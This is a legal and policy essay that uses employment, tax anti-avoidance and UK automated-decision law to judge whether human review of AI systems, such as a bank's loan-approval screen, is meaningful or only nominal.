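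Deliveroo probably won where Autoclenz lost because its business could cope with substitutes. One rider regularly used them and kept 15–20% of the fee for himself. Autoclenz's site manager, by contrast, could not have run the site if valeters had come and gone as the new terms allowed. The timing of the substitution clauses can't explain the different outcomes, because both companies added theirs late.

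Wolters Kluwer's *Not Delivering*, a critical commentary on the ruling, points out that only two of roughly 100 riders in the area had used the clause. Even if those two were running small businesses, it doesn't follow that the rest were. The commentary contrasts the ruling with a Dutch Supreme Court ruling from earlier in 2023, which treated Deliveroo's couriers in the Netherlands as employees despite similarly broad clauses in their contracts. The UK judges had used a test that put the facts of the work first, in almost the same words as Convention 193 later did. But the test doesn't settle whether an option that almost nobody takes is one of those facts.

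For AI tiers, the Dutch answer seems better. A rider's right to send a substitute affects what he owes Deliveroo even on days when he rides himself, but a clerk's power to reject a loan helps the applicant only if the clerk considers using it. So an inspector shouldn't accept a "reject" button as proof that a person decides, even if the bank would never punish anyone for pressing it. And if one clerk out of 50 reads the applications properly, the inspector learns little from that about the other 49.

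### Australia's preference for written terms

Australia's highest court, the High Court, gave the written contract much more weight in two judgments of February 2022. One of them, *ZG Operations & Anor v Jamsek & Ors* (2022), concerned two truck drivers who worked for the same business for 40 years. They began as employees, but in the mid-1980s the company refused to keep employing them, so they bought their trucks from it, formed partnerships with their wives and invoiced it for deliveries. A lower court looked at the "substance and reality" of this arrangement and decided that they were still employees.

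The High Court unanimously disagreed. A majority held that if the parties have put all the terms of their relationship in a written contract, and nobody shows that the contract is a sham or otherwise ineffective, a court must classify the relationship by the rights and duties in that contract.

According to the law journal LSJ (2022), the High Court of Australia used the same approach but reached the opposite result, in the worker's favour, in *Construction, Forestry, Maritime, Mining and Energy Union v Personnel Contracting Pty Ltd* (2022). A labour-hire company had signed up a backpacker as a self-employed contractor and sent him to a building site. The name the two sides gave the relationship was irrelevant. *High Court clarifies test for determining employee or independent contractor*, a note by the law firm MinterEllison, explains that the company set the backpacker's pay, had a right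 to control him and could end the engagement if he disobeyed.

The Australian judges also distrusted labels, but they relied on the rest of the contract. The advantage of this approach is that both sides can work out their position on the first day, without waiting to see how the working relationship develops. Parliament reversed it anyway. Since August 2024, the amended Fair Work Act has required courts to consider the real substance and practical reality of the relationship, including how people carry out the contract. High earners can opt out, and the change doesn't extend to other laws.

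In an AI deployment, the software's permissions are the closest equivalent to contract terms. They are better evidence than a contract because people can ignore a contract term, but an agent without access to the payment system normally can't make a payment. An inspector could therefore use permissions to estimate the most that a deployment might do alone. Permissions don't show whether the person who can approve an action reads anything before approving it.

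### Five questions for an AI deployment

Uber's drivers were independent on paper, and the judges asked how much Uber had left them to decide. When a human reviewer is in charge of an AI system on paper, an inspector can likewise ask how much the deployment leaves the reviewer to decide.

| What Uber controlled | Question about the deployment | Answer that suggests more autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | Who sets the outcome, such as the size of a loan and its interest rate? | The system sets it, and the reviewer can only accept or reject. |
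| Contract terms | Who chooses the criteria, and can the reviewer depart from them in an unusual case? | The system applies criteria that the reviewer can't see or change. |
| The choice to accept a ride | What does the reviewer see, how long do they have, and what happens if they often say no? | They see a short summary for a few seconds, and get a warning if they hold up the queue. |
| How drivers did the job | Does the software steer the reviewer towards one answer? Do managers score them on it? | Rejecting takes a written explanation, approving takes one click, and managers track how often the reviewer agrees with the system. |
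| Contact with passengers | Can the reviewer check the original documents or speak to the person affected? | Everything the reviewer knows comes through the system. |

An inspector would have to weigh the answers to these questions together, as the judges weighed Uber's five forms of control, so two inspectors might disagree about a borderline case. Any control by Uber counted against the company, but with AI it matters who has the control. If a clerk has to follow an interest rate table that managers wrote, the clerk has little freedom, but people still decided the rates.

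A bigger gap is that the questions cover only the actions that reach a reviewer. Uber's drivers drove every ride, but a clerk reviewing payments may see only the few that a second AI model passes on, so good answers about the clerk reveal very little about the deployment as a whole.

### Where the comparison is weak

Courts look past the contract in employment cases to protect the weaker party, but they don't do so in every area of law. The UK Supreme Court distinguished Uber's case from an earlier one about value added tax on hotel bookings, where the judges had started from the contract because tax law generally leaves businesses free to choose their own structure. The method depends on the law's purpose. If a company uses autonomy tiers only for its own planning, its description may be good enough, but if a tier is meant to protect loan applicants, relying on the bank's description would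 let the bank decide whether they get the protection. Applicants have even less say in that description than Uber drivers had in their contract, which the drivers at least had to accept.

Evidence is a harder problem. Uber's drivers knew what their work was like and had money at stake. Nobody at the bank is in quite that position. The agent has no wages to claim and can't testify about how carefully a clerk read its proposals. The applicant has an interest in the answer but sees only a refusal. The clerks know the most, but a clerk who admits to clicking without reading is admitting to not doing the job, and some may honestly believe they are reading.

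The comparison still has some use. The site manager who helped the valeters win had no claim of his own, and a bank's managers and engineers could give the same kind of evidence. An approval log can also record every click to the second, far more detail than the tribunal had about the valeters' days. But the bank keeps that log, and someone needs a reason to ask for it.

AI regulators may therefore learn more from the enforcement parts of the EU directive than from its definition of employment. Authorities must open cases themselves when they suspect a wrong classification, and Article 6 requires countries to provide for inspections and to train their officials, with access to experts in algorithmic management. An employment tribunal can usually wait for a worker to bring a claim, but an AI regulator could wait years for a complaint about a rubber-stamped loan.

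## How tax law treats steps that exist only for the label

Autoclenz and Uber wrote contracts that didn't match how people worked. In tax avoidance schemes, by contrast, the steps usually happen and the paperwork describes them accurately, but nobody would have taken them if they didn't reduce a tax bill. Since the 1930s, British and American courts have been deciding when to ignore such steps.

A bank could add an approval step for the same kind of reason. Suppose a rule puts a loan agent in a lower tier if a person approves each loan before the bank issues it. The bank's agent has been issuing loans alone, so the bank adds a screen that shows a clerk the applicant's name, the amount, and "approve" and "reject" buttons. Pressing "reject" would stop the loan, but the screen gives the clerk nothing to judge it by, and no clerk rejects a loan in the first year. In an email, a manager explains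 that the screen is "for the tier" and mustn't slow anything down. Unlike the review in the earlier bank examples, which was real before it decayed, this one never had any effect, and its designers didn't want it to.

### Documents that nobody meant to follow

The narrowest test comes from a dispute over a car. Mr Snook raised cash through a deal in which, on paper, a finance company bought his car and hired it back to him. He fell behind on the payments and lost the car, then argued that the purchase and hire were a pretence to disguise a loan.

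In *Snook v London and West Riding Investments* (1967), Lord Justice Diplock defined a sham as acts or documents that the parties use to give the appearance of creating certain legal rights and duties, when they intend to create different ones or none. All the parties must share that intention, and Snook lost because the finance company had meant what it signed. Tax courts use the same definition, which the UK Supreme Court found too narrow in the car valeters' case.

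The bank's approval screen isn't a sham, because the bank and its clerks intend that pressing "reject" will stop a loan. It would be a sham if the bank issued each loan first and the clerks filled in approvals afterwards, knowing that nobody would act on them. An inspector who used only this test could catch forged reviews but would miss reviews in which clerks approve loans without scrutiny.

### What the statute was meant to cover

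Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares in another business. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have paid tax on a dividend. Instead, in September 1928, she created a new company, had the shares moved into it under a tax rule for corporate reorganisations, and dissolved it six days after creating it. She received the shares, sold them, and reported a capital gain, which was taxed less than a dividend.

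In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court accepted that Evelyn Gregory had followed the words of the statute and that people may reduce their tax by lawful means. It still ruled against her because it read "reorganisation" as meaning the reorganisation of a business, and her new company had never done any business.

The British equivalent came later, in *W T Ramsay Ltd v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1981). Ramsay, a farming company with a taxable gain of about £188,000, bought a ready-made scheme to create a matching loss. It acquired a company and made it two loans on the same terms, then used a right to move the interest from one loan to the other. The loan that now paid double interest rose in value, and Ramsay sold it at a profit that was supposed to be tax-free. Its shares in the company lost a similar amount of value, and Ramsay wanted to deduct that loss. The profit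 and loss offset each other, so Ramsay's overall financial position was unchanged apart from fees.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted that every document was genuine but refused to look at the loss by itself. It held that a loss the plan had always paired with an equal gain was not the kind of loss that the tax on gains dealt with.

The House of Lords later adopted a general formula in *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance v Mawson* (2004). A court works out what the statute was for, looks at the transaction realistically, and decides whether the statute was meant to apply to it. The taxpayer, a Barclays company, won. It had bought a gas pipeline from the Irish state gas company for about £91 million, leased it back and claimed the tax allowance for buying equipment. The seller couldn't spend the money, which went through a Jersey company and back to Barclays as security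 for the rent. The tax authority argued that this was circular. The judges unanimously held that the allowance depended on whether the buyer had spent money on equipment for its leasing business, which it had, so what the seller did with the money was irrelevant under that statute.

So the bank's result depends on why the rule requires approval, and the judge has to guess if the rule doesn't say. If lawmakers wanted a person to consider each applicant's case, nobody has done so, viewed realistically, and the screen doesn't count as approval. But if they only wanted a named employee to be able to halt payments in an emergency, the clerk with a "reject" button can do that, and the bank wins as Barclays did.

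### A real change and a real purpose

American courts built a more demanding test on Gregory's case, and in 2010 Congress put it in the tax code as section 7701(o). Under this *economic substance* rule, apart from any federal income tax effects, a transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way" and the taxpayer must have a "substantial purpose" for it. Before 2010, some courts accepted transactions that met only one of these conditions.

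Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, met neither. According to *Patel v. Commissioner* (*United States Tax Court Reports*, 2025), he formed two small insurance companies. His medical businesses paid them just over $4.5 million in premiums over the four years at issue and deducted the payments. The businesses also kept buying commercial insurance against many of the same risks, for about $68,000 to $106,000 a year. His insurers paid 51% of their premiums into a shared pool and got much of the money back in less than a year. The premiums stayed close to the limit for favourable tax treatment, and his assistant once asked by email "what the max is that we can pay into the captive", meaning his own insurer.

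The Tax Adviser's *Penalties under codified economic substance doctrine upheld* explains that the judges took the circular payments and inflated premiums to show that the arrangement hadn't meaningfully changed his insurance position, and the emails to show that he had wanted a smaller tax bill.

The most useful detail for an inspector may be that Patel never bought his medical malpractice cover, the insurance a surgeon needs most, from his own companies. An inspector could learn as much from how a bank reviews its other loans. If reviewers get the full file and half an hour for a large corporate loan, where a mistake would hurt the bank, but only a name and two buttons for a personal loan, the bank can evidently run a proper review and is choosing not to for personal loans.

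The government doesn't always win. Bloomberg Tax's *Perrigo Ruling a Blow to IRS Use of Economic Substance in Audits* (2025) reports that a Michigan judge found a drug maker's dealings with its Israeli subsidiary had a business purpose other than tax planning. According to EY's *IRS and pharmaceutical company file cross-appeals in case on economic substance doctrine* (2026), the court approved a refund of $89.2 million, and both sides have appealed.

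This test applies to the approval screen if "tax" is replaced with "the tier". The screen fails both conditions because it didn't change the outcome of any loan, and the manager's email rules out any purpose other than the tier.

### Reading several steps as one

Most tax avoidance schemes have several steps, each of which looks ordinary on its own. In *Furniss v Dawson* (1984), a family had found a buyer for its companies. Instead of selling directly, the family members swapped their shares for shares in a new Isle of Man company, which sold the family's companies to the buyer the same day. This would have postponed their tax, but the House of Lords taxed them as if they had sold directly. Lord Brightman said a court could do this only if the steps formed a planned series and the step it ignored had no business purpose apart from avoiding tax.

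Courts will only go so far in joining steps together. In *Craven v White* (1988), the House of Lords refused to join them because the later sale was still uncertain when the owners took the first step. This gave people who design schemes a reason to build in some uncertainty. In 2004 the judges dealt with this in a case about Scottish Provident, an insurer that had traded options with a bank to create a tax loss. The insurer and the bank had set the terms to leave a small but genuine chance that the plan would not be completed. The judges disregarded that chance because it served no commercial purpose.

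The bank might try something similar after reading about approval logs. It could tell clerks to reject one loan in 500 at random, so that the log no longer shows a 100% approval rate. The rejections would be real and would deny some applicants their loans, but they wouldn't show that anyone had considered an application.

The largest recent example is Project Soy, a four-step scheme that the telecommunications company Liberty Global carried out over four days in December 2018. According to the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), the first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper through dealings between related companies. In the fourth, a Liberty affiliate sold its stake in a Belgian telecoms group to Liberty's British parent, at a gain of $2.4 billion. A mismatch in a new US tax law let Liberty treat the gain as a dividend out of the paper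 earnings and deduct all of it. Liberty sued for a refund of almost $110 million.

Liberty admitted that the first three steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. But it argued that they were basic business choices, such as forming a company, which the rule didn't cover. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed by two votes to one. The statute defines a "transaction" to include a series of transactions, so the court assessed Project Soy as a whole. Otherwise, it pointed out, advisers would soon learn to protect any scheme by including an ordinary step. The court therefore ignored the first three steps and treated the sale as taxable.

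Liberty admitted that it probably wouldn't have taken the first three steps without the fourth. An inspector could similarly ask whether the bank that split its loan agent into three tools would have deployed the scoring tool without the other two. If not, the three tools belong to one system. An address checker that the whole bank uses would stay outside it. The inspector could then disregard any step that has no effect and classify what remains. If that step is the approval screen, what remains is an agent that issues loans without a person deciding.

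### A course nobody could defend as reasonable

In the Finance Act 2013, the UK Parliament added a *general anti-abuse rule* for schemes that the courts' other methods do not stop. The rule covers arrangements that have a tax advantage as a main purpose. HMRC, the UK tax authority, must show that entering into the arrangements or carrying them out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions involved.

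The word "reasonable" appears twice so that a judge who personally finds a scheme unreasonable must still let it stand if sensible people could hold the opposite view. The judge looks at whether the result fits the policy behind the tax provisions, whether the scheme has contrived or abnormal steps, and whether it exploits a gap in the law. It helps the taxpayer if the scheme followed an established practice that HMRC had accepted at the time.

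HMRC must also obtain an opinion from an independent advisory panel before it uses the rule, and courts must take that opinion into account. The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, concerned a company that rewarded its directors with gold, which they promptly sold for cash. A supposed obligation to pay the same amount to a trust in the future was meant to cancel out their taxable income. The panel decided that this was not a reasonable course of action.

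The approval screen would probably fail this test too. The bank added it to qualify for the tier, and the step is contrived because it gives the reviewer no information to review. But the bank would have a much better defence if most of its competitors used the same screen and the regulator's guidance had accepted it. A regulator that adopted this test would need to be careful about which practices it tolerated early on.

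### The same screen, and two variations on it

The bank is certain to keep its lower tier only under the sham test. The other tests all give the same result for the approval screen, assuming the rule's purpose is to have a person consider each loan, but they give different results for two similar cases.

In one case, the bank introduced a proper review for good reasons, but over the years its clerks stopped reading the files. In the other, the bank cares only about the tier, but it sets up a good review in which clerks see the whole file, have enough time, and stop many bad loans. The table shows whether each test would count the approval step towards the lower tier.

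| Test | Empty screen added for the tier | Real review that has decayed | Working review added only for the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purposive reading | No | No | Yes |
| Economic substance, both conditions | No | No | No |
| General anti-abuse rule | No | Yes | Yes |

The anti-abuse rule does not cover the review in which clerks gradually stopped reading, because nobody arranged it to get a lower tier. That is reasonable for a rule aimed at abuse, but it leaves applicants unprotected when a review decays in this way. A manager who learned that the clerks had stopped reading and kept the review going to get the lower tier would be harder to defend.

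Economic substance gives the strangest answer. The working review changes the outcome for applicants, but it fails because the bank wanted it only for the tier. The bank could reply that saving money by catching bad loans is a separate purpose, and it might win. But its tier shouldn't depend on what its managers wrote in emails, because applicants get the same protection either way.

Purposive reading gives the right result in all three columns. For AI tiers, we could therefore drop the condition about purpose, but we should keep the condition about effect. Measurement would determine whether a review step has an effect, and a useless step wouldn't count even if a bank added it with the best intentions.

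### The freedom to arrange one's affairs

The classic case for the other side comes from the same year as Gregory's. The Duke of Westminster paid his gardener partly through a deed that promised him a weekly sum for seven years, whether or not he kept working there. The gardener understood that, on top of this sum, he would normally take only the rest of his old wages. Payments under a deed, unlike wages, reduced the Duke's tax. The tax authority argued that the payments were in substance wages.

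The House of Lords ruled for the Duke by four votes to one. Lord Tomlin wrote that every man is entitled, if he can, to order his affairs so that he pays less tax than he otherwise would. He dismissed the idea that a court could set aside people's legal rights in favour of "the substance". The deed did create different rights, since the Duke would have owed the money even if the gardener had left.

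Later courts narrowed this principle without abandoning it. The judges in Ramsay's case said that under it they could not look behind a genuine document, but could read the document as part of the plan it belonged to. The judges in Gregory's case had accepted much the same freedom to reduce tax by lawful means before ruling against her.

The principle also has some force for AI, because tiers are supposed to change behaviour. A regulator that attaches lighter duties to human review wants banks to add it, so it has little reason to object when they do. Judge Eid, who dissented in Liberty's case, made a similar point about tax. Congress offers many tax benefits to encourage things that companies wouldn't otherwise do, such as investing in carbon-neutral energy, and a court that disregarded whatever people did for a tax benefit would defeat those laws. This is a good reason to count the working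 review, but not the empty screen, unless lawmakers decided that a click was enough.

The Tenth Circuit acknowledged that Congress can grant a tax benefit to a transaction with no economic substance, and cited an export incentive that did so. An AI rule could likewise provide that a particular form of sign-off always qualifies. Such a rule would be easy to apply, but banks would then buy the cheapest sign-off that satisfied it.

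### The dispute over when the American rule applies

Uncertainty is the more serious objection. Section 7701(o) covers only transactions to which the economic substance doctrine "is relevant", and Congress didn't define "relevant". It told courts to decide whether the doctrine is relevant as if the section had never been enacted. Sixteen years after enactment, courts are still working out the doctrine's practical limits, according to Forvis Mazars' *Economic Substance Doctrine After Codification Key Cases* (2026).

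Judges have taken three positions on whether a court must decide that the doctrine is relevant before applying it. The trial judge in Liberty's case thought this was not a separate question, because the doctrine applies whenever a transaction lacks economic substance. The U.S. Tax Court rejected that reading in *Patel*, in an opinion by Judge Jones that 17 other judges joined. The court reasoned that the word "relevant" would be redundant if it meant only that a transaction failed the two conditions. It looked at how earlier courts had treated similar transactions, found a close match in a 1995 case about a company's own insurer in Bermuda, and held that the doctrine was relevant to Patel's companies.

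The appeal judges in Liberty's case said they didn't need to decide whether relevance is a separate step. They held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to get a benefit Congress didn't intend. Judge Eid called this "a blank check" for the government to attack transactions it dislikes. In August 2026 the Tenth Circuit refused to have all its judges rehear the case. Three of the 12 judges dissented, relying on *Patel*.

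Patel and Liberty would probably have lost under any of these approaches. The choice of approach would matter for the working review that a bank adds only to get the tier. Under the trial judge's approach, the review fails the purpose condition and doesn't count. Under the appeal judges' approach, it would count, because lawmakers meant to reward such a step and so the doctrine wouldn't apply. The Tax Court's approach depends on earlier cases, which a new AI rule wouldn't have. A legislator who borrows the test should therefore specify when it applies, rather than leave this to the courts as Congress did.

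The Tax Court used *Patel* again in May 2026 against another owner of a small insurer (Federal Tax Procedure, *More on the Economic Substance Doctrine (ESD) and Relevancy in § 7701(o)*, 2026). The Patels have appealed to the Fifth Circuit (Lucero, *Eye Doctor Appeals Microcaptive Tax Payments At 5th Circ*, 2026), and another case, *Harty*, is pending (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, 2026). In a brief filed in *Harty*, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026) argues that people can't have fair notice of a rule without clear limits, and that the doctrine shouldn't apply at all to a choice between options the tax code allows.

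Business groups made much the same argument in support of Liberty. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* summarises their worry that the tax authority, the IRS, could challenge routine transactions that comply with the tax code. That worry is fair when a company makes an ordinary transaction and a judge later objects to it. But Liberty had little basis for complaining of surprise. It took Project Soy through sixteen versions and followed reports that the Treasury planned to close the gap. Before it finished the plan, advisers told it that new regulations could apply retroactively.

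The Treasury did issue such a regulation, but the trial judge struck it down because officials had skipped the required public consultation. The general doctrine then blocked Liberty's 2018 refund claim, which the regulation had failed to do. Later Treasury regulations generally closed the gap, according to TaxProf Blog's *Liberty Global and the Economic Substance Problem* (2026). Detailed rules are easier to follow, but officials can write them only after someone has found the gap, and can make mistakes in writing them.

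### Clearance, disclosure and penalties

Uncertainty does less harm if people can get an answer before they act. British companies planning a share exchange like the one in *Furniss v Dawson* can ask HMRC to confirm that the exchange has genuine commercial reasons, and HMRC has 30 days to reply. This works well for common transactions, but advance answers are hardest to get where the law is vaguest. HMRC doesn't give formal clearance under the general anti-abuse rule, and the IRS generally won't rule in advance on economic substance. This is understandable, because answering every such question would help scheme designers find the exact limit of what the authorities would accept.

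Procedure can protect taxpayers as well. The UK's advisory panel stops HMRC from using the anti-abuse rule purely on its own judgment. The United States has moved the other way. *Codified Economic Substance* (Hodes and Silva, 2026) reports that in 2022 the IRS relaxed its internal procedures for raising economic substance. Even so, the court threw out the Patels' economic substance penalty for 2013 because the IRS agent hadn't properly obtained a supervisor's approval, which was required for certain penalties.

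Disclosure duties help the authority in return. Since 2004, promoters of schemes with certain warning signs have had to report them to the UK tax authority, and users have had to put the scheme's reference number on their tax returns. The authority learns about a scheme while it is still spreading rather than in an audit years later. The United States has similar duties, though the ones for small insurers like Patel's are being challenged in court. A Texas judge struck down the IRS's designation of some of these arrangements as "listed transactions", its more serious category, but upheld its authority to require disclosure of them as "transactions of interest". Mealey's *IRS Cross-Appeals Ruling That Vacated Microcaptive Listed Transaction Rule* (2026) reports that both sides have appealed.

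Congress also set a lower penalty for taxpayers who disclose what they did. When a taxpayer underpays by $100,000 because of a transaction without economic substance, the penalty is 20%, or $20,000, if the return describes the relevant facts, and 40%, or $40,000, if it doesn't. Under section 6662(i) of the tax code, an amended return that adds the facts doesn't count if the taxpayer files it after the IRS first contacts them about an audit, so taxpayers can't safely wait for an audit before disclosing.

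This partly answers the complaint about fair notice, because someone who is unsure where the line is can halve the penalty rate by disclosing the transaction. But the penalty is strict, so a taxpayer who disclosed everything and honestly followed an adviser's opinion would still owe the 20%. That seems harsh while judges disagree about when the doctrine applies. A regulator could avoid this problem with AI tiers. If a bank had disclosed its approval step, the regulator could correct the bank's tier without fining it. The Patels didn't disclose, and the court approved the 40% rate for 2014 and 2015. Describing the premiums accurately on their returns would have halved the rate, but it would also have given the IRS a good reason to audit them.

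## When human involvement counts in automated decisions

Data protection law already has a test for automated systems, whereas the tests from employment and tax law would need adapting before anyone could apply them to AI. If a UK bank's software turns down a loan application, for example, the bank's duties depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the refusal, whatever the bank's policy calls the process.

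According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a French law of 1978 barred courts from judging people's behaviour solely by automated processing. An EU directive extended the protection in 1995, and since 2018 it has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have a legal effect on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way, as refusing an online credit application does.

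An introductory note to the GDPR explains the word "solely" as "without any human intervention". Read literally, that would let a bank escape Article 22 by having a clerk press "refuse". The EU's data protection authorities rejected this reading in guidelines published in 2017. *Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI's legal report for London councils, explains that the guidelines treat a decision as solely automated unless the human part in it is meaningful and more than a token gesture. Refusals that a clerk rubber-stamps therefore count as solely automated.

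### What depends on Article 22A

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and Parliament has now added the authorities' interpretation to it. Articles 22A to 22D replaced the UK's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. According to Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles don't apply to decisions made before that date. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Whoever applies this test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as in credit scoring.

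The old article prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects unless the person had explicitly consented, a contract made the decision necessary, or legislation authorised it. The new articles allow most of them, with safeguards. The bank must give the applicant information about the decision, let them put their case and contest the result, and provide human intervention. Tighter restrictions still apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

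This makes it easier to admit that a decision is automated. Previously, a bank that admitted it might have had to stop using the software, so it had a strong reason to claim that a clerk decided. Now it mostly has to explain the decision and run a proper appeals process. The drawback for applicants is that a person might not consider their case until after a refusal, and then only if they ask.

The test covers only significant decisions about people. A system that recommends videos usually falls outside it because the effect on the viewer is small, as does ExxonMobil's drilling-data agent because it doesn't make decisions about anyone. A general rule for AI tiers could use the same test of human involvement but would need a wider scope.

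### The ICO's criteria

Parliament didn't define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, gave its interpretation in March 2026, in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of that guidance, the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
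- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data behind the decision.

Someone has to review every decision before the organisation applies it to the person affected. Spot checks aren't enough because they leave some decisions with no human involvement. The organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer took part.

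In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness. A manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning, so the human involvement is meaningful. In another, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit. Those decisions are solely automated because a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result.

Three ways of reviewing loans show how the criteria work together. Suppose that in each case the clerk has had suitable training.

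| Criterion | The clerk sees only a name and an amount | The clerk has the full file but doesn't read it | The clerk reads the full file, but after the refusal has gone out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review comes before the decision takes effect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clerk has authority to change the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, but too late |
| Clerk takes the relevant data into account | No | No | Yes |

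All three produce solely automated refusals. The late review could still serve as the human intervention that the safeguards require, but it doesn't change how the law classifies the original refusal. An inspector could discover the missing information and the late timing by looking at how the software works, but would need evidence of what clerks do with the files to discover that they go unread.

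None of these criteria concerns motive. If a bank set up a human review only to avoid the ADM rules, the review would still count as long as it worked. It would also count under the purposive reading that courts use in tax cases.

The guidance is not yet final. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May and in July still listed it as being drafted, with a final version due in winter 2026. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the government announcement *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), described the guidance as still forthcoming on 13 November. The regulator plans to withdraw the previous version only when the new one is ready, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

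*Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that regulations in force since 12 May also require the regulator to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. For now, Article 22A binds organisations, but the detailed criteria are the regulator's draft interpretation, which a court could reject. The central idea seems unlikely to change, because the ICO's older guidance already ruled out token gestures and rubber-stamping.

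### What employers told the ICO

The best evidence of how the test works in practice comes from hiring. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired* (2026). The employers used software to score CVs and written answers, assess candidates through games or psychometric tests, and evaluate what candidates said in video interviews and how they said it. They mostly used it for jobs with many applicants, and for graduates and other beginners with little on their CVs.

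Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions. They argued that people were meaningfully involved because hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose by hand which candidates would go on to the next stage.

The ICO concluded from employers' evidence that many were probably making solely automated decisions. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its study, reports that officials frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Employers also couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications.

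The volume of applications explains a lot of this. In one of the ICO's examples, a company gets about 10,000 applications for 100 places. If every applicant took the assessment and a manager spent five minutes on each result, the review would take more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The company bought the software to avoid that work. The ICO's *Key findings* chapter describes this tension between efficiency and human involvement, and reports that it was most noticeable when employers were rejecting people.

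Because employers didn't realise they were making automated decisions, they hadn't set up the safeguards that the law requires for them, and their privacy notices didn't fully inform candidates. But many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO considered a good basis to build on.

The ICO didn't audit anyone, and the employers who took part had volunteered, so we can't estimate from the study what share of all employers have the wrong label. The study doesn't name the employers or the tools, or examine what happened to candidates. Still, volunteers had little reason to show the regulator evidence against themselves, so it is more striking that they did. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

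Official statistics can contain the same mistake. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment published alongside the draft guidance, reports that only 1% of UK businesses said they used ADM in 2024. It also reports that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that ADM is rare because people remain involved in many systems. The recruitment study gives good reason to doubt that inference, since most of its employers would have given the same answer. The assessment also cites a survey of organisations using AI in which 84% said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight, but a hiring manager who glances at a dashboard could honestly say that they check the outputs.

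### Two kinds of decision in one hiring round

The ICO illustrates its finding with a tool that rates each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see the rating and the candidate's answers, and has been trained to review every score. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated because the manager has rubber-stamped them.

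Suppose there are 1,000 candidates: 200 green, 300 amber and 500 red. The manager properly considers all the green candidates and 100 of the amber ones, invites 50 of them to interview, and rejects everyone else. The software has in effect rejected the 700 candidates the manager didn't consider, so the employer's claim that "a manager reviews every candidate" is true of only 30% of the decisions.

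An inspector who sampled only successful candidates could easily miss this, because all 50 people who got an interview had a manager's full attention. Of the 950 rejections, the manager considered only 250, or about 26%. Rejected candidates need a second look the most, but a strong applicant whom the software wrongly rated red has almost no chance of getting one.

The manager in the ICO's example is reacting to the software's colour rating, and would have read the same person's answers if the rating had been green. A recruiter who rejects a CV after ten seconds is at least reacting to something in the CV, even if the judgment is poor. An employer could object that recruiters skimmed CVs long before they had software, and nobody called those rejections automated. This is a reasonable point about the quality of human decisions, which the ICO's test doesn't guarantee.

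The ICO classifies each decision separately, whereas an autonomy tier applies to a whole deployment, so a rule about tiers has to cover deployments whose decisions involve humans to different degrees. The draft guidance takes a cautious approach to a similar problem, advising organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone if they can't reliably separate the people their decisions significantly affect from the rest. By the same logic, the whole hiring round would go into the higher tier unless the employer could show which candidates a manager had considered. Averaging across candidates would be worse, because an employer could raise its score by having managers spend longer on candidates who would have got an interview anyway.

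### Why designers don't count

A recruiter decides how much weight a hiring tool gives to being adaptable or resourceful, and psychologists may help build the assessment. An employer might argue that these people are involved in every decision the tool makes.

The ICO doesn't count designing a system as human involvement in its decisions, because designers finish their work long before a particular person applies and can't change what happens to that person. Someone who only enters data into the system doesn't count either. If design did count, no decision would ever be solely automated, since people designed every automated system.

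But sometimes a person has decided in advance. A shop that doesn't take a certain payment card has made that choice, and the card reader only applies it. The ICO doesn't regard the rejected payment as a decision by the card reader. It takes the same view of the yes-or-no questions that recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether an applicant has the right to work in the UK. The software applies a fixed rule and doesn't evaluate the applicant.

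Whoever writes a fixed rule knows what will happen to everyone it covers. An employer that requires the right to work knows it is turning away every applicant without it, but a recruiter who gives "resourceful" a weight of 20% doesn't know which applicants will fail as a result. This limits what an employer could gain by calling a score cut-off a fixed rule, because the cut-off may be fixed, but the score comes from an evaluation of the applicant.

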